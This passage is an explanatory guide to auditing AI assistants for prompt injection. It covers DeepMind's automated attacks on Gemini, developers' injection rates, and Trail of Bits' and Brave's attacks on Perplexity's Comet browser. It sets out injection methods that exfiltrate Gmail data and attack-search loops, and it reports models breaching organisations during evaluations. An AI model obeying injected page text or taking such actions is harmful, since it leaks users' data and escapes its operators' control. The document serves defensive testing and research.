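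The auditor first collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and discards any whose success the retailer would accept. The auditor then tailors the attacks to this assistant. A general-purpose attack might try to make the model swear, while a tailored one would try to obtain another customer's address or a refund on a non-returnable item. The auditor pairs every attack with a way to detect success automatically. For refunds, that means reading the refund service's log, since the assistant can promise a refund without issuing it or issue one without mentioning it in the reply.

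Auditors have to send test attacks by the route an outsider would use. Pasting text straight into the model bypasses the mail filter and so doesn't test it. Auditors also need to test help pages, attachments and delivery notes separately. They can automatically vary the wording, encoding and format of a familiar attack to see how easily the filters miss it, though an adaptive test, in which the attacker studies the defence, is much harder to pass.

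Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the auditor repeats each attempt and reports a rate. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 300 attempts, this is about 5%. So if all 300 attempts fail, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate for that mix of attacks is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Tests of the model can therefore refute the criterion proposed earlier for this assistant, that no outside text can cause a forbidden refund, but can never confirm it.

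Rules enforced in ordinary code are easier to test. OWASP recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted tool calls directly to the service that enforces the rules. If the refund service rejects $101, $5,000 and a negative amount, and the auditor confirms the $100 limit in its code, the auditor can pass that control outright. A rule that exists only in the system prompt cannot pass this way, because nothing enforces it once a prompt injection succeeds.

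Some checks don't require an attack. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, so an auditor who reads the assembled input and finds a password or access token in it can report a fault without having to extract the system prompt.

### One test for each layer

The table gives one test per layer for the retailer's assistant. The numbers are examples, and the retailer would have to agree to them before testing starts.

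| Layer | Test | Evidence kept | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Send 300 e-mails with hidden instructions that seek forbidden refunds, through the normal mail route | Each e-mail, the full model input, tool calls, the refund log and all version numbers | The service pays no forbidden refund; the report gives the rate as "below 1%" and lists every attempted refund call |
| Model | Put a fixed set of jailbreaks to the current model release, under the retailer's system prompt, and repeat it when the provider changes the release | Release name, settings, all replies, the grading rules and a sample that a person has checked | No reply contains material that the retailer has ruled out, and the new release does no worse than the old one |
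| Infrastructure | Give two invented customers different secret markers and send their e-mails at the same time, 200 times | Both sets of inputs and replies, with times, plus the cache settings | Neither customer's marker appears in the other's input, tool results or reply |
| Data | Ask the order database for one customer's record with another customer's credentials, without using the model | Credentials, order numbers and the database's responses | The database returns no record |

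The application fails the data test once the search returns the record, even if the model would not have revealed it, because OWASP considers the information to have already crossed a trust boundary. The same layer includes the retrieval store, where an auditor can add a marked page the way a contractor would. The auditor first confirms that a search returns the page, since otherwise a harmless reply is not evidence of the model's resistance. Some tests should use a marked page that isn't the best match for the question, because the software that reorders search results can bring up unexpected pages. Afterwards, the auditor deletes the page and checks that it is gone from the website, the index and any cache.

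For agents, OWASP recommends testing long conversations separately from single messages, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. It also suggests testing the people who approve actions. For example, if the retailer's staff approve 80 large refunds a day, the test could check whether they would notice one whose justification came from an injected note. Another test checks whether the assistant can suppress or alter its own logs under attack, which would undermine the evidence for every other test.

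OWASP asks testers to define the minimum coverage before testing and to report what they left out. For example, an auditor who had no time to test image attachments should list that omission among the findings.

### Leaks through shared caches

The serving software runs the model and divides the machine's time among many requests. It may store its intermediate results for the opening of one input and reuse them when another input starts with the same text, so the second reply begins sooner. If customers share this cache, an outsider can send a guess, time the reply, and infer whether somebody else recently sent the same opening. This only confirms guesses, but an attacker who tries likely names could find the one unknown name in a standard letter.

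A fault in the retailer's own code could do more damage. If the application saves replies to avoid paying for the same answer twice, and files each one under the customer's question alone, the second person to ask "Where is my order?" could receive the first person's address. The marker test in the table would catch this, provided that both invented customers ask identical questions. The retailer could fix the fault by filing replies under the customer's identity as well, or by no longer saving replies that contain personal data.

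To test for timing leaks, the auditor sends a prompt with a long, previously unused opening from one account with the provider, then sends the same opening from a second account. The auditor compares the second account's reply times with those for openings that are new to both accounts. A consistent difference over a few hundred pairs suggests a shared cache. The retailer can't repair the provider's cache, but it can ask for a separate one and keep customer details out of prompt openings until it gets one.

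Retrieval stores can leak in a similar way. SC Media reports that OWASP warns attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents in a shared system, even when login controls are in place.

### Runaway cost

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth because an attacker can now trigger expensive computation at almost no cost. Eilon Cohen, head of research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can become dozens or hundreds of operations as it calls tools, runs code and retries failed steps.

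The cost can grow much faster than the number of operations, because the application usually sends the whole accumulated input to the model at every step. If the first call contains 4,000 tokens and each later call adds 1,000, then n calls process

4,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1) / 2

input tokens. An ordinary refund with three calls takes 15,000. An e-mail that traps the assistant in a loop of 100 calls takes 5.35 million, about 357 times as many, before any discount for cached text. A limit of 20 e-mails an hour per sender wouldn't help much, since the loop needs only one.

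Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and circuit breakers, which automatically cut off abnormal use. To test them, the auditor could make the order-lookup tool always return an error, then send a normal e-mail. The assistant passes if it stops after ten calls, which by the formula would use 85,000 tokens, and hands the case to staff. Other customers' e-mails must still get answers during the test. The evidence is the call log, the provider's bill for the test and the waiting times of the other e-mails. The test also covers accidents, because a broken tool can cause the same loop without an attacker.

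### Keeping tests away from real systems

Testing an agent can do real damage, because a successful attack makes the agent act. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April and that one model's malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code, ran on 15 systems. Testing the retailer's assistant is much less dangerous, but the assistant could still pay out money, change real orders or e-mail attack texts to real customers.

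OWASP also advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live application. A safer, simplified version may not have the live system's faults. The auditor can test safely and still match the live application by using a copy that runs the same code and gives the model the same tools, but connects them to a separate refund ledger, invented orders and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The copy's passwords and access tokens should work nowhere else. A firewall should block every outgoing connection except the one to the model's provider, and the test account needs its own spending cap.

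Before sending the first attack, the auditor should check the barriers that isolate the test copy. Instructing the model to stay inside the test environment doesn't isolate it, because the tests are attempts to make it ignore instructions. To check the barriers, the auditor runs a simple program inside the copy that tries to reach an outside address the auditor controls, and then the live refund service. Both attempts have to fail, and the auditor includes the record of those failures in the audit evidence. Someone should watch outgoing traffic throughout the tests and be able to shut the copy down.

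Tests on the copy can't detect a setting that differs in the live application, so the auditor compares the two configurations line by line. Then, with staff watching, the auditor sends the live refund service one request for $101 on an order the retailer placed itself.

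## Google DeepMind's attack testing of Gemini during development

Unlike the retailer, Google DeepMind can retrain the model it tests. It has attacked successive versions of Gemini, its family of language models, since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that writes attacks, tries them on the model and improves them. The company then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which announced the study, calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. Gemini 2.5 resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.0, but one attack still succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations.

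### What the simulated attacker could see and change

Suppose someone asks Gemini to summarise their latest e-mail, which an attacker wrote. Gemini calls a tool that fetches the e-mail, and the attacker's text enters the model's input. The input also contains something private from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker succeeds if Gemini then calls a second tool that sends the number out.

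The study's threat model, which defines the attacker's goals and abilities, assumes an honest user and an attacker who controls only the content that the tool fetches. The attacker may know what the user will ask and what kinds of data Gemini handles, but never sees the conversation or the private value, so one attack text has to work across many conversations. While preparing the text, the attacker can query the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, while a grey-box attacker also learns the probabilities the model assigns to particular outputs. Shi and colleagues consider grey-box access realistic because attackers can often estimate these probabilities indirectly. They also assume that the tool always fetches the attack text, which favours the attacker.

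Shi and colleagues built 12 scenarios by combining three kinds of private data, two sets of tools and two text formats. The data were passport numbers, US social security numbers and password-reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters. One set of tools could read and send e-mail, and the other could read a calendar event that the attacker had shared and rewrite its description. The fetched content was either plain text or JSON, a structured format that restricts how an attacker can write. They also simulated financial transactions, which are closer to the retailer's problem, but they published only the data-theft results and describe them as representative.

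Each scenario had 2,000 synthetic conversations. The system prompt and the user's request never changed, but each conversation had its own history and private value. The team used some conversations to develop attacks and kept others for the final test.

A program checked the tool calls and counted an attack as successful only if Gemini called the right function with the attacker's address or calendar event and the private value. Printing the call as ordinary text didn't count. The attack success rate in this study is the share of test conversations in which a single attack text works, and Shi and colleagues report the rate for the best text each method found.

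### The automated testing loop

The team found its first successful injections by hand but couldn't keep up that way, because new model versions arrived quickly and the same attack didn't always produce the same result. The automated loop has five steps:

1. Generate: a program or another language model produces a candidate attack text for one scenario.
2. Run: the system inserts the text into the fetched content of a random batch of development conversations, usually 25 to 50, and sends each one to Gemini.
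3. Score: the system checks how often the attack worked, or how close it came.
4. Revise: the system keeps the promising candidates, changes them and returns to step 2 with a new batch.
5. Test: once the search ends, the system tries the finished texts on conversations that played no part in it.

The simplest score for an attack text x is its success rate over the N conversations in the batch:

score(x) = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

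where A is 1 if Gemini sends out the private value in that conversation and 0 if it doesn't. If x works in 20 of 50 conversations, it scores 0.4. Early in a search, though, almost every candidate scores 0, which gives no clue about which one to improve. The three main methods get round this in different ways.

Actor-Critic uses one model to write attack texts and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability Gemini assigns to the attacker's desired tool call. Beam Search starts with a plain request, appends random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Both methods need grey-box access because they use these probabilities. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only Gemini's output. It measures edit distance, which is how much editing would turn that output into the desired tool call. A call to the right function with the wrong contents is closer to the desired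 call than an ordinary summary is, so TAP would keep the attack text that produced it.

### Results against undefended Gemini 2.0

The team first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that had no defences against indirect injection. The public version had further safeguards around it. The table shows the published results averaged over the 12 scenarios.

| Method | Access | Average success rate | Lowest and highest | Queries to find the best text |
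|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Black-box | 87.5% | 12.4% to 100% | 1,080 to 4,860 |
| Beam Search | Grey-box | 71.4% | 10.0% to 98.6% | 12,519 to 250,375 |
| Actor-Critic | Grey-box | 54.8% | 12.0% to 99.4% | 270 to 23,760 |

In every scenario, at least one method found a text that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful text at under $10.

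TAP had the least access and still did best, so hiding output probabilities would not have protected the model. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues found little correlation between the probability of the tool call the attacker wanted and the attack's success rate. One reason they give is that averaging probabilities over the whole call can hide a very improbable first token, without which the call never starts.

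Longer secrets were harder to steal. TAP's average success rate was 98% for passport numbers and 74% for reset tokens, and the other two methods' rates dropped further. This offers the retailer little reassurance, since order numbers and postal addresses are short.

The wording of an attack also greatly affected its success rate. The team took a weak attack text and repeatedly dropped vowels and changed capitals at random, keeping the best version. After 100 steps, its success rate on unseen conversations had risen from 4% to 32%.

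### Added defences under static and adaptive tests

The team then added eight defences, one at a time, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. To save computation, it used only the scenario with a calendar, a passport number and plain text, where the best attack on the undefended model had succeeded every time. The static test used attack texts found by searching against the undefended model. For the adaptive test, the team ran the search again with the defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate reached by any of the three methods.

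| Defence | How it works | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes injection to the model and shows examples, before the fetched text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the fetched text throughout and tells the model to distrust instructions in it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the fetched text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the fetched text, not to expose private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
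| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is too improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an injection has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has a separate model check whether the response obeys the fetched text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has a separate model check whether the response fits the user's request, without showing it the fetched text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

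The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. For example, Actor-Critic's success rate against spotlighting rose from 18.0% to 82.4%. In the other eight combinations the adaptive attack did worse, probably because the defence gave the search a poor signal. That doesn't make the defence stronger, because an attacker facing the retrieved-data classifier, for instance, could still use the static text that succeeded 68.2% of the time. An auditor should therefore run both tests and report the higher rate.

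The two defences that did best, the warning and the user-instruction classifier, may be hard to use in practice. A blanket warning would interfere when a user wants Gemini to send private data to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that both defences did well because the attacker in the test wants only one extra tool call, and that they might fail against a longer chain of actions.

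The retailer has another problem, because a customer's e-mail is both the request and the untrusted text. A classifier that compares a refund with the e-mail asking for it will register a match. The classifier could still help against instructions in a help page or a delivery note, which are separate from the customer's request.

Defences can also make a model less useful. In earlier experiments, the team had Gemini 1.5 models summarise 1,000 spam e-mails, none containing an injection, using 10 different prompts. The retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 82.1% of the summaries from the Flash model and 31.1% of those from the larger Pro model. The team blames the choice of classifier, which its makers had tuned to detect harmful content. Moving the examples after the fetched text stopped more attacks but lowered summary quality from 0.29 to as little as 0.12 on an internal scale.

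Some results also reversed between versions. With spotlighting, at most 3% of static attacks succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the model often returned a blank reply. Up to 75.2% succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scenarios differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Shi and colleagues say such contradictions were common and recommend testing every new version afresh.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5

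Adversarial fine-tuning means further training on attacks paired with the responses the developer wants. For Gemini 2.5, the team first generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data. It then ran the testing loop to find successful attack texts and had a model write thousands of variations on them. To get a good response to each attack, it added the warning defence and used the user-instruction classifier to keep only responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. The team trained the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them.

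The training examples included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training carried over to a new tool. Both scenarios in the table use passport numbers and plain text. The team searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5.

| Scenario | Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
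| E-mail | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues call a reduction of about 47%. Resistance to random tokens improved most and carried over to the calendar. Resistance to fluent attacks improved less, and TAP remained almost as effective on the calendar as before. The team thinks that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the gain, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. The table can't separate the two effects, because the two model generations it compares differ in more than this training.

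Before the new searches, the team ran a static test of 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the fine-tuning. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

Google DeepMind found no noticeable loss of ordinary ability. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, on par with other top models, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. A general decline would probably lower that score, but the score is less likely to show whether the model has become too suspicious, for example by refusing to follow a colleague's e-mailed instructions when the user has asked it to follow them.

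The team tested the fine-tuned model with the same search methods it had used to create the training attacks, and says it can't quantify how well fine-tuning protects against unknown methods. It also tested only text-based attacks that needed a single extra tool call.

Against TAP in the calendar scenario, the warning defence helped far more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 let through 94.6% of attacks without the warning and 6.2% with it, while Gemini 2.0 with the warning let through 10.8%. Application builders can add such a warning themselves.

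### What an application builder can use

The testing loop is more useful to the retailer than Google DeepMind's numbers. TAP needs only the model's output and a few thousand queries, so the retailer's auditor could run a similar search on the isolated test copy. The auditor would replace the passport numbers with invented orders and use the test refund ledger to score each attempt. The auditor should keep some conversations out of the search so that the final success rate is measured on customers the attacker hasn't seen.

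The published rates could be too high or too low for a real product. Google's products have defences that the study left out. Google lists safeguards in the surrounding system and separate models that detect malicious instructions. But products also give attackers more opportunities. Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini-powered assistants through e-mails and calendar invitations. When the user asked about their messages or events, the injected text could switch on a home appliance or start a video recording of the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. After they told Google about the threats, Google added specific defences, and the researchers lowered their assessment to between very low and medium.

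A test of the model alone couldn't have revealed the appliance risk, so the retailer needs to repeat the tests on the whole assistant after connecting its own data and tools. These tests should include attacks that need several tool calls in a row, which the Gemini study left out, and harmless e-mails to count false alarms.

Google treats defending its own products as continuing work. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's security team that prompt injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

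### Developers' prompt-injection figures in 2026

Model developers now publish more about prompt injection. Google claims in its Gemini 3 model card that the model resists attacks better, but VentureBeat, a technology news site, points out that the company gives no absolute attack success rates. Anthropic and OpenAI do give rates, some of which come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects indirect injections through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe one such competition.

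The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's figures come from its report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's report, July 2026 | OpenAI's report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
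| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both reports, and its two rates differ by seven percentage points. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition, while TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising press coverage, reports that Anthropic used 1,130. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them. Readers therefore can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one report, and Astra's was nearly a third of Sol's in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant. But OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, and ratios from one set of attacks may not hold for another.

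Attack success rates depend on the safeguards, the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, running Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts in that setting was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

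OpenAI's internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that this is a share of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in use. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks that fail rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so Astra's rate of successful attacks is 0.21%, about 18 times lower than Sol's. On Gray Swan's attacks, Astra's rate was only about three times lower. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of the difference between these reductions. But OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so the internal test, like the Gemini study, may mostly measure resistance to a familiar kind of attacker.

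Comparisons over time are difficult because developers replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests for this reason, and TechFeed reports that Gray Swan's current benchmark replaced one on which Claude models scored close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because some of the difference may come from the change of test rather than improvement in the model.

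Gray Swan's benchmark also replays attacks collected earlier, so it is a static test of any newer model. Old attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 18% of the time, while a new one succeeded 94.6% of the time. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who studies it.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might use, up to 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable, by the same 95% calculation that the retailer's auditor used for 300 failed e-mails. A retailer that chose Opus 5 on this evidence would also be relying on tests of a browser agent, while its own assistant reads e-mails and issues refunds.

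## Perplexity's Comet browser before and after launch

Before releasing its web browser, Comet, the San Francisco start-up Perplexity paid the security company Trail of Bits to attack the browser's AI assistant. Comet is built on Chrome's technology. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* describes a sidebar where users can ask the assistant to summarise a page, send an e-mail or buy something. In April 2025 Trail of Bits tested the assistant and found several ways to steal a user's e-mails. Perplexity has since said it fixed these flaws before launch. But 16 days after the launch, Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another attack that began with a request for a summary and read the user's Gmail.

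A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one site from reading what another site shows, so a forum can't read the e-mail open in the next tab. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's account of its attack, Chaikin and Sahib point out that this policy is useless against a hijacked assistant. The assistant acts as the user, in a browser where the user may already be logged in to e-mail, a bank and an employer's systems.

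### Threat modelling as the first step

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes an audit that began with a threat model. Before testing any attacks, an auditor who builds a threat model works out what is worth stealing, what an outsider can control, and how data could travel between the two. This helps the auditor choose which of many possible attacks to try.

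The team divided Comet into two main trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. The machine holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, which keep the user logged in, and the servers host the chat and agent sessions. The team then looked at the tools that carry data between these zones. Trail of Bits names three, and the last column of the table shows what an attacker could gain from each.

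| Tool | What it does | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a web address | Brings page text into the agent's session | Puts instructions in front of the model |
| Controlling the browser | Carries out the agent's commands on the user's machine | Opens sites where the user is logged in, and sends data to other sites |
| Searching browsing history | Brings private data into the agent's session | Shows which sites the user has visited |

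Each tool has an ordinary purpose, but an attacker can combine them to steal a user's email. The agent fetches the attacker's page, opens Gmail in the user's browser, reads the messages and then visits a URL that sends them to the attacker. An auditor can test three steps of this attack: whether page text can trigger a tool call, whether the agent will open a logged-in site that the user didn't mention, and whether it will send what it read there to a stranger. Reliably blocking any one of these steps would stop the theft.

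The retailer's auditor could draw the same kind of map, with the order database in place of Gmail and the reply e-mail as the route by which data could leave. The map only helps with routes that its makers think of, though, and attackers later reached parts of Comet that the April exploits had not reached.

### Four techniques with one goal

Trail of Bits identified four classes of injection technique:

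- **Summarisation instructions.** The page tells the agent how to summarise it. The user has asked for a summary, so the agent often treats these directions as part of the job.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presents a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) or a validation step that the agent supposedly has to complete.
- **Fake system instructions.** The page contains text laid out like a message from the system.
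- **Fake user requests.** The page contains text laid out like a message from the user.

The last two exploit the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues later measured.

The team built five exploits from these techniques, combining two in some of them. All five were meant to make the agent take the user's e-mails from Gmail and send them to the attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled.

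In most of the exploits, the page sent the agent to a harmless-looking address that redirected it to Gmail, where the agent copied whatever it found. A filter that searched the page for mentions of e-mail would have missed these exploits. A better check would compare the final address, after any redirects, with what the user had asked for.

One exploit used two web pages in sequence. The first impersonated the user and gave the agent permission to share personal data with the attacker's site, and the second relied on that permission. An auditor who tested each page separately could easily miss the exploit, since the second page might fail without the first.

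Trail of Bits published no attack success rates. It wrote that the agent "often" followed certain kinds of text, which shows that the weakness existed but is too vague to compare April's version of Comet with a later one.

### The exploit that depended on typing errors

One of the five exploits contained a fake system warning with three accidental misspellings. When Trail of Bits corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The exploit worked when the team restored the misspellings, and they concluded that it depended on these errors.

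The team doesn't explain why, but the model may have learned to recognise such warnings in their usual spelling. The result fits the Gemini study, where random changes to spelling and capitals strengthened a weak attack.

If a colleague corrects the spelling of an attack in an auditor's report, the developer may test the corrected version, see it fail and close the finding, although the original still works. The auditor should therefore save the attack as a file, exactly as sent, with a cryptographic hash to show that nobody has changed it. The auditor should also record the model version, though an outsider may have trouble obtaining it. The AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agents, lists Comet as closed source and its model specifications as "unsure".

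The number of attempts also matters. If both spellings worked half the time, a tester who tried each once would have a 25% chance of seeing the misspelt version succeed and the corrected one fail. If the misspelt version succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and the corrected one in 1 of 10, a gap at least that large would arise only about 0.5% of the time if spelling made no difference. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often it tried each version.

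For the same reason, developers should include variants of the saved text when they retest. A repair that stops the saved text may not stop the same attack with slightly different wording or spelling.

### The five recommendations

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit for companies that build AI into their products:

1. Make a threat model from the start, covering trust boundaries and data flows.
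2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different validation rules for each.
3. Test regularly with a library of injection techniques, including attacks that take several steps.
4. Give the agent only the permissions that its job requires, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor the AI's input like any other untrusted input.

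The second is hard to carry out completely, because the model reads everything as one stream. The fourth doesn't depend on the model, because the browser's own code could enforce it. Summarizing a page rarely requires access to Gmail, so the browser could refuse to open other logged-in sites during a summary. All five exploits as described would then fail.

Limiting Comet's access is difficult because its appeal is that it works across a user's accounts. To check a flight on a web page against the user's calendar, for example, it must read both. Perplexity could set permissions by task, but the browser would then need a reliable way to tell which task the user had asked for.

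### Brave's report and the incomplete fix

Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025. PPC Land reports that Perplexity first offered the browser to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, then released it free to everyone on 2 October.

Brave was building its own browsing agent and examined Comet for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit discussion and clicks the button to summarize it. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The assistant looks up the e-mail address on the user's Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in Gmail, and posts both in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the account. The user does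 nothing after the first click, and the attacker only needs to be able to comment on a public site.

The disclosure took less than four weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovers the vulnerability and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
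| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that Perplexity has repaired the fault |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reports it again |

Brave competes with Perplexity and had an interest in publicising the vulnerability, but Perplexity acknowledged it within two days, so its existence isn't in dispute.

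The 13 August result is the one an auditor should study. Brave doesn't report how many attempts it made, and a small number wouldn't have proved much. Even if 20 attempts had all failed, the attack's success rate could still have been as high as 14%, by the same 95% calculation as before. The test may also have covered too narrow a set of attacks, since the later notice is about the kind of attack, not the original text. A regression test after a repair therefore needs many attempts, reworded versions of the attack, and instructions hidden in other places.

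Chaikin and Sahib propose four defences that overlap with the April recommendations. The browser should keep the user's request separate from page content, check the agent's planned actions against that request, ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. The check on planned actions resembles the classifier that did best in the Gemini tests. In the demonstration, a user who read the confirmation request could have stopped the attack before the reply went out.

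### Was the weakness closed before launch?

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in Trail of Bits' account that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's findings are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of that statement, because the same kind of attack worked in both April and July. Each time, the user asked for a summary, the agent obeyed text on the page, and the attacker obtained information from Gmail.

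At least three explanations are possible. Perplexity may have blocked the five exploits without removing the weakness behind them. Its repairs may have worked at first and then failed after a change to the model or the code. Or it may have protected against pages an attacker owns but not against comments on a legitimate site. The third explanation seems the least likely, because the model receives both as page text.

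The first explanation best fits what happened later. Brave's own attack appeared to fail on 13 August, but related attacks still worked. This is an inference, though, and Polley's statement could be true of the specific exploits.

Three documents would settle the matter: the full audit report, a dated list of the changes Perplexity made between April and July, and the results of running the April exploits against the launch version. Neither company appears to have published any of them. Trail of Bits refers readers to a Perplexity blog post and a research paper for the company's response. The paper is evidently *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which lists Polley among its authors and is dated 25 November, more than four months after the launch. It describes Perplexity's later defences but doesn't show which of them were in place in July.

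A company that buys an application after an outside audit has the same problem. The retailer's auditor should ask its suppliers for the version tested, the open findings and the retest results. A public summary with a quotation from a satisfied client includes none of these, even if it is accurate.

### BrowseSafe and its benchmark

BrowseSafe is Perplexity's detector for injected instructions in web pages. Zhang and colleagues, of Purdue University and Perplexity, apply it when a tool returns outside content. They mark in advance every tool that could return such content, including tools that read e-mail, calendars and files. The detector checks the raw content while the agent plans its next step, so users don't have to wait for it. If it finds an attack in any part of a page, the system replaces the whole result with a notice to the agent about what happened.

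The team also built a benchmark of 14,719 web pages, based on 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users. They added attacks that varied in purpose, placement and wording. Both harmful and harmless pages contained distractors, such as hidden form fields and code comments that resemble the places where attackers put instructions. Without these, a detector could score well by flagging any page with hidden text.

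The distractors lowered average accuracy across more than 20 detection models, from about 90% on pages with none to 81% on pages with three. The models were better at finding attacks in hidden code than in visible paragraphs that another model had rewritten to fit the page.

Zhang and colleagues trained BrowseSafe on 11,039 of the pages and tested it on the other 3,680, of which 1,835 contained attacks.

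| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.1% | Share of attacks that the detector flagged |
| Precision | 97.8% | Share of flagged pages that contained an attack |
| F1 score | 0.904 | Recall and precision combined |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.2% | Average of recall and the share of harmless pages passed |

The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it can hide a weakness in either part. BrowseSafe's high precision pulls the score up to 0.904 although the detector missed 15.9% of the attacks, or about 290 pages. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports a detection rate of 91% and puts the missed share at nearly 10%. Those numbers match the balanced accuracy and the F1 score, and the true miss rate in the paper is about half as high again.

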